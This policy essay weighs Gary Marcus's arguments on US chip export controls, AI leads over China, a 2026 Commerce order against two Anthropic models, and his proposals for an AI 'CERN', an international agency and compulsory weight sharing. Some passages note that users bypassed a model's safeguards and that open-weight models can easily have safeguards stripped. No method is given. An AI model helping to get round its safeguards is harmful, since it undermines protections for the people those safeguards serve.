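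Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a podcast interview in April 2026 that thanks to the Chinese company Huawei, the computing power to train a model like Anthropic's Mythos was "abundantly available in China". He also said that Chinese companies buy Nvidia's chips "because our chips are better". These claims are compatible, since a buyer might prefer the better of two plentiful products, though Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* argues that both can't be true. But Huang was arguing for permission to sell, and abundance in China would make American sales look harmless.

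A report about Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, suggests that good chips are still scarce in China four years after the first export controls. According to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026), Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. A company with enough good domestic chips would not expect that, so one of China's strongest labs apparently still depends on American hardware. The sources are anonymous and describe a forecast, and Moonshot might adapt better than it expects. Still, the report is the best available evidence against Marcus's July claim that the controls would do little to hold China back.

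### Scarcity and efficiency

Marcus added his second objection only after DeepSeek. "We accidentally upped their technical game," he wrote, and he quoted Angela Zhang's argument in the Financial Times that China's efficiency gains were a direct response to the restrictions. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made the same argument two days later. The argument is plausible because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, whose slow connections gave its engineers a strong reason to reduce data transfer between chips.

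Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who defends the controls, agreed that necessity may have led DeepSeek to find some techniques before American companies did. But he argued that DeepSeek would still have benefited from many more chips, and that without them it could not jump to the next generation of reasoning models as quickly as OpenAI had. Marcus quoted this reply at length, recommended the interview as "a terrific defense of export controls" and agreed that chip supply would still matter, but he thought Brundage "undersells software advances and oversells hardware quantity".

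Some simple arithmetic favors Brundage. Roughly speaking,

effective computing power = number of chips × efficiency of the software

By Epoch AI's count, about seven times as much AI computing power has gone to the United States as to China since 2022. If Chinese engineers double their efficiency, the American advantage falls to 3.5 times, but it returns to seven when American engineers adopt the same techniques. The real ratio for training is uncertain, since Chinese labs rent chips abroad and companies in both countries use many of their chips to serve customers. But the same reasoning applies to any ratio, and Marcus himself says that new techniques spread within months or weeks. If so, American labs will soon share any efficiency gains China makes and still have more chips.

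Like Patel and colleagues, Dario Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published that January, that DeepSeek's savings fitted the existing trend and would not reduce the demand for chips. Marcus, in *AI Geopolitics debate! My conversation with China's Victor Gao*, conceded that American labs would have made the same savings before long. He seems not to have noticed how much this weakens his suggestion, in the same post, that the controls had perhaps forced China "harder towards important efficiency gains". If the savings were coming anyway, a shortage of chips can have brought them forward only a little.

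Marcus also had a more radical answer to Amodei, who had written that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips. Marcus pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, and he guessed that with the right software, hundreds or even dozens of chips might be enough. Chip controls would then be nearly useless. But nobody has written that software, and spending has so far risen. In November, Marcus (2026) complained in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that training was "ridiculously expensive and getting more expensive", citing a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models had cost $10 billion to develop. As long as the best models cost that much, a country with few chips is at a disadvantage.

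DeepSeek was a poor test of the controls because the early rules still allowed sales of the H800 and a similar chip, the A800. Gregory Allen, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, testified to Congress that former officials had told him the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. BIS did not block the two chips until October 2023. In the year between, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) therefore concluded that America needed smarter controls and should not lift them.

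Chips may also have reached China illegally. Tatlow (2026), in *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer*, reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, may have diverted billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Marcus (2026), in *Jensen is cooked*, wrote that when Huang defends sales to China he "practically comes off as a lobbyist for China". The following month Marcus (2026), in *Something appears to be rotten in the state of Nvidia*, described "what looks like Nvidia's dodging export controls". Huang told a Senate hearing the next day that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Newsweek, December 2026).

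Marcus can consistently want companies to obey a law he considers unwise. But if he is right that China "wound up with all those chips", he has weakened his own best evidence against the controls, which was that China caught up despite them. If China bought, rented and perhaps smuggled the chips it needed, its progress doesn't show what it could have done without them. The leaks show that Washington has struggled to enforce its rules, which is a real but separate objection to the policy.

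### What a short lead is worth

Marcus doubted the value of a lead well before DeepSeek. In his August 2023 "Dud" essay, he asked whether nobody might win the "AI war", and in March 2024 he forecast "very little moat for anyone". After DeepSeek, he wrote that America's advantage had proved fleeting and that the Biden administration had gambled "an awful lot for a short-term advantage".

Marcus is mostly right that leads are short, but it doesn't follow that they are worth little. Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic held back in April 2026, is a good test of whether they are. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviewed the public evidence on the model's ability to find software flaws and, separately, to exploit them by turning them into working attacks. Epoch AI found a real jump in exploiting flaws, which put Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend,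 but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

A seven-month lead is long enough to be useful. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organizations so that they could secure their software before comparable models spread. A hostile government that had such a model first could have spent those months breaking in. The advantage is temporary, however, because defenders who use the time well end up with safer software but gain no power over a rival that has since built a similar model. It is also unclear how much Mythos improves the ability to find flaws, which is another reason not to treat it as a decisive weapon.

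It is also hard to say how much of the lead came from the controls. Stapp calls America's advantage in computing power "the main thing keeping us ahead", but American companies also have more money and had a head start. The Moonshot report suggests that stricter controls could lengthen the lead by some months, which could matter at least for hacking.

### How soon very powerful AI arrives

Amodei's case for export controls depends on a lasting lead. He argued that AI systems could eventually help build better AI systems, so a country temporarily ahead might improve faster than its rivals and stay ahead. Transformer describes similar beliefs spreading among many Biden officials after ChatGPT. They came to think that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. These beliefs made chips look like the obvious chokepoint.

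On that view, it hardly matters if the controls give China a strong chip industry by the mid-2030s, because the contest will be over by then. But if very powerful AI is decades away, the same controls can look self-defeating, because China will have time to build its own chips, and American companies will have given up a market that Huang valued at $50 billion for 2025 alone, along with the research those sales would have paid for. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defends looser controls on the assumption that superintelligence is not close.

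Amodei wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Marcus called these "made up dates" and offered him a $100,000 bet that such AI would not exist by the end of 2027. Amodei sounded more certain than anyone could be, but AI has since progressed much faster than Marcus expected. A policy that assumes a long wait is riskier now than it was in January 2025.

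Amodei's argument depends not only on the date but also on a head start compounding, and there is little sign of that so far. American labs already use AI heavily in their own research, yet the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind. Compounding may begin only when AI can do nearly all of the research. Until someone shows that the effect exists, the stronger argument for the controls is the more modest one about hacking, which doesn't depend on AGI or lasting dominance. That argument justifies losing some American chip sales, but not the much larger risks Marcus raised in 2023, including a conflict over Taiwan.

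### The order against Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the model itself and on Mythos 5. According to a discussion on ChinaTalk, the order cut off access for foreign nationals, presumably including some Anthropic employees, which halted use of the models.

The next day, in *The White House's shambolic AI policy*, Marcus called the order a "cut-off-your-nose-to-spite-your-face" measure. He said officials panicked after Amazon showed them that users could get around Fable's safeguards. He argued that people can do this to essentially every LLM, so the discovery was neither new nor likely to be specific to Anthropic. He also thought the government had acted hastily and selectively, with little attention to the consequences, and wrote that no industry can thrive under a government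 that appears "arbitrary and capricious".

Marcus wrote that Anthropic had partly brought the order on itself by overselling the dangers and power of its products and by repeatedly calling for export controls. The second charge is a little unfair, since Amodei had argued for keeping chips from China, which is very different from keeping an American model from foreign employees in the United States.

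Marcus's complaint about procedure is stronger than his complaint about substance. Weak safeguards in every model are reassuring only if no model can do much harm. A bypass matters more in a model that can write working attacks on software, and in May Marcus had co-written an essay that treated Mythos as a national security issue. He also exaggerated when he wrote that the government had effectively shut down "an entire thriving industry", since the order covered two models from one company. But if all models had the same weakness, an order against one company was a poor way to deal with it.

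Marcus supported government oversight of AI companies. Ten days before the export control order, Trump had signed an executive order that encouraged companies to test their models before release. Marcus welcomed it but thought it too weak, because the tests were voluntary and mostly concerned cybersecurity. He wanted the government to examine any major advance for the full range of known risks before companies deployed it widely. Under such a system, officials would have had to judge Fable's safeguards before its release on June 9. Instead, they blocked the model after customers had begun to use it, and withdrew the order on June 30.

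## Marcus's proposals for international cooperation

Marcus has made two separate proposals for international cooperation on AI. One is a "CERN for AI", a shared research laboratory like the European physics center. The other is an international agency that would help governments coordinate their AI rules. In July 2026 he revived the laboratory proposal as part of a larger plan, in which the United States would stop trying to beat China and make AI companies share their models with scientists.

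### The laboratory

In a 2017 New York Times essay, which Asharq Al-Awsat reprinted, Marcus called for an international AI mission modeled on CERN, with machine reading as its first goal. He has since dated the idea to a talk he gave in 2016. He argued that neither universities nor companies would build a machine that could really read. Such a machine would have to parse sentences, connect their content with other knowledge and infer what the writer left unsaid, and each of these problems could occupy a university lab for a lifetime. Companies had enough money, but the need for profit pushed them toward narrow problems such as placing advertisements. Marcus envied CERN's thousands of scientists, its billions of dollars and its practice of sharing results with the world.

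Marcus did not say which countries would join an AI laboratory modeled on CERN or who would pay for it, and he did not mention China. CERN's member governments contribute roughly in proportion to national income. An AI laboratory on that model would need a treaty and a budget, and Marcus did not propose either.

Part of his argument has aged badly, since companies built the LLMs that now read and summarize long documents. One of those companies was OpenAI, which he had called tiny because it had about 50 employees. His broader point, that companies neglect research that doesn't pay, is still plausible, and by 2023 he was applying it to safety. In May he told the Senate that the world might need a neutral, global body like CERN for AI safety. In a post that autumn, he complained that the large companies had collectively failed to find a way to keep LLMs factual or to stop users from getting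 around their safeguards.

Others have since taken up the comparison with CERN. In September 2026 the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos responded to OpenAI's announcement that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, he urged scientists to develop an institutional response quickly (Koukoulopoulos, 2026). Scientists may not want a few companies to control the tools. That is a better reason for a public laboratory than the one Marcus gave in 2017, because companies can clearly make scientific breakthroughs.

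### The agency

Marcus and Reuel (2023) called for a "global, neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI" in *The world needs an international agency for artificial intelligence*, published in The Economist in April 2023. Anka Reuel was then a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford. Governments, large technology companies, non-profits and academics would guide the agency, which would work on both policy and technology. For example, it could consider how to penalize people who spread misinformation on a large scale, and build tools to measure how much misinformation comes from AI.

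Marcus and Reuel offered two models without choosing between them: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has the right to inspect, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which advises member countries that make their own laws. An advisory body would require little of the United States or China, but an inspectorate might send foreign officials into the data centers of OpenAI and DeepSeek. In their article, Marcus and Reuel asked for support from governments and big business but did not give a budget or mention China.

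At the May 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Dick Durbin mixed up the two proposals. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he described CERN as "the International Arbiter of nuclear research", which better describes the IAEA. Durbin then asked how an international body could get authority over AI developers everywhere. Marcus said this was "probably over my pay grade", but he wanted the United States to lead and the whole world to take part. He thought companies might welcome common rules because they would not want to train a separate model for each of 190 countries.

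Altman surprised Marcus by backing the idea, and gave Durbin a better answer. He said the United States could set standards that other countries would have to work with, because of its power over AI companies and the chip supply. His answer is awkward for Marcus, who objects to using that power to restrict China's supply of chips.

Marcus has since put more weight on a national agency. In *Replies to Senate Queries*, his written answers to the senators, Marcus (2023) listed a global agency as one of eight recommendations, alongside a national agency and a licensing system. *Taming Silicon Valley* calls a national agency "the single best thing that Congress could do". Hendrix (2024) quotes this line in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley*, an interview about the book. Marcus told Hendrix that he did not expect Congress to create one soon, and he discussed public money for AI research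 but not an international body.

The libertarian Reason Foundation attacked the Economist proposal. Its *An international AI regulatory agency would threaten free speech, politicize AI* warned of a government that could monitor how people use AI and punish unapproved uses. An advisory body could not punish anyone, but the objection is reasonable when it comes to misinformation. China requires chatbots to follow the Communist Party's views, so the US and Chinese governments would not agree on what counts as false. An agency that included both countries would do better to stick to technical problems, such as testing how well models can hack.

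### The first six options

Marcus published his list of seven options for the Trump administration on July 20, 2026, days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Marcus rejected or doubted the first six:

1. **Do nothing.** OpenAI and Anthropic would survive or fail without subsidies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon could still meet American needs, including classified work, but China might take much of the market.
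2. **Outlaw open source.** Marcus thinks it is too late, because people already have the models and would keep sharing them on the dark web and in countries without a ban.
3. **Build a regulatory moat.** Rules that kept out cheaper Chinese competitors would raise prices, slow progress and probably crush American startups, all to help two companies.
4. **Bail out the big labs.** His answer was "Just no".
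5. **Ban Chinese models.** He saw this as a variant of the regulatory moat that would also raise prices and stifle innovation.
6. **Buy out OpenAI and Anthropic.** The government would pay "two cents on the dollar" and turn them into national laboratories, where accredited scientists would compete for access. Marcus saw poetic justice in this, since the companies had largely trained their models on other people's work without paying. But he feared that the government would use the data for mass surveillance.

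Marcus's objection to doing nothing is hard to reconcile with his other views. If LLMs earn as little as he says, the United States would not lose much by conceding the market for them. The proposed buyout price is also implausible, given the two companies' revenue and the constitutional requirement that the government pay fair compensation for property it takes.

Marcus judges the ban on Chinese models only by its economic effects. The usual argument for a ban is security, and he assumes that the government would not want to use Chinese models for classified work. A ban limited to sensitive uses would avoid most of his objections, but he does not consider one.

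### The seventh option

Marcus calls the seventh option the most promising. The United States would stop trying to win the AI race and would instead help make AI a global public good. It would outlaw closed-source AI by requiring all developers to share their models' weights, architectures and training data with accredited scientists and research organizations. It would also make a deal with China to dedicate AI to the public good, with an international effort on medicine and science. Marcus suggests this could earn Trump a Nobel Peace Prize.

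He also describes the plan as "putting AI in the public domain", which would go much further than giving access to accredited scientists, because anyone could use it. Accredited scientists are a small group, and a government could limit their access to research. The narrower version is more specific and easier to defend.

Either version raises a copyright problem. Marcus supports public ownership partly because AI companies used the public's writing without paying for it. But if the companies had to share their training data, they would pass on copies of the same books and articles, and the writers still would not be paid. In 2023 he told senators that companies should train on copyrighted work only with permission. His proposal would also have to require licenses, or let scientists inspect the data without copying it.

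### What Xi offered

Marcus thought the time might be right for cooperation because of a speech that Chinese president Xi Jinping had given three days earlier at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to the official transcript, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), Xi said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not a solo performance by one country. He encouraged open source, said that AI must always remain under human control, and promised to keep providing AI-related "international public goods". Marcus wrote that he did not know whether to take Xi at face value, but that the speech gave "a tremendous opening for discussion". The Chinese news site Guancha left out this doubt when it summarized his essay the next day. Its headline, *美AI学者喊话特朗普：跟中国合作吧，早说美国赢不了* (2026), presents Marcus as urging Trump to cooperate with China.

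Xi's concrete promises were modest. China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in training programs and seminars over five years, set up cooperation centers with groups such as the African Union, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather warning system. He also celebrated the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which has 29 founding countries (Lim and Lim, 2026, *Chinese President Xi Jinping urges equitable development at Shanghai AI forum*). None of these promises would require Chinese companies to share training data or open their laboratories to Americans.

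China also has its own reasons to promote openness. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions to the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described the new organization as a bid to compete with the United States over AI governance. She thought that popular open models gave China a rare chance to make other countries depend on its technology. Xi was therefore still competing, though his offer could still be worthwhile, since a country can gain influence by providing something useful.

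Chinese openness may not last either. Schaefer noted speculation that rising training costs and greater risks would lead Chinese companies to stop releasing their best models. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) quoted analysts that month who warned that Beijing might soon tighten its rules. If that happened after Congress had made sharing compulsory, American companies would give away their models and get little back.

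### Whether the plan could work

CERN is a poor model for cooperation between rivals. Particle physics has little direct commercial or military use, and CERN's founding convention keeps it out of military work, so governments lose almost nothing when it publishes a result about the Higgs boson. An advanced AI model can earn billions of dollars and help its owner break into other countries' computers. A laboratory that worked only on medicine would be easier to agree on, but the general-purpose models that are useful in medicine also have many other uses.

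Sharing weights could also spread dangerous abilities. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that people who download a model can often remove its safeguards easily. Nobody can recall the copies, either. Under the seventh option, Anthropic might have had to give outside scientists the weights of Mythos while it was still withholding the model from the public. Accreditation would keep out most criminals, but every additional institution with a copy gives spies another place to steal it from.

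Governments could reduce this danger by letting scientists study models on secure computers that prevent them from copying the weights. This would serve much the same purpose as Marcus's 2023 request to the Senate that independent scientists examine models before release. But it would not make AI a public good in the sense he now intends, because the companies would still decide who could use their models and for what.

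Accreditation does less to resolve the tension in Marcus's views on open models. In January 2025 he wanted Congress to investigate whether Meta's open release of its LLMs had helped China. Eighteen months later, he wanted to force every company to share more than Meta had, since Meta released its weights but not its training data. If the scheme accredited Chinese scientists, it could give Chinese labs the details of the best American models. If it excluded them, AI would not be a global public good and China would have little reason to sign.

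Marcus's change of goal partly explains this. In 2025 he still wanted an American lead, and someone who no longer wants one need not object to helping China. But his July questions for Congress about trade secrets and espionage suggest that he still objects. The two positions are consistent only if he wants an exchange in which each country shares because the other does. Espionage and Meta's release of its models don't qualify, because China gives nothing in return.

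An exchange requires verification, which the July essay does not discuss. A company could hand over last year's model and keep a better one secret, and scientists could not tell from the files they received. Inspectors might do better by tracking advanced chips and large data centers, since training the best models takes so many of them. But that would require something like the inspection agency that Marcus and Reuel considered in 2023, so the exchange would need the agency as well as the laboratory. Neither the United States nor China seems likely to admit foreign inspectors to data centers that its military may use.

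Less ambitious cooperation is more plausible. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thought the two countries might find a rare shared interest in AI safety, and noted that their governments were still working out the form of a dialogue on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) announced Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact", which would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact is much closer to the agency of 2023 than to the seventh option, and the United States and China could accept it without giving up the race.
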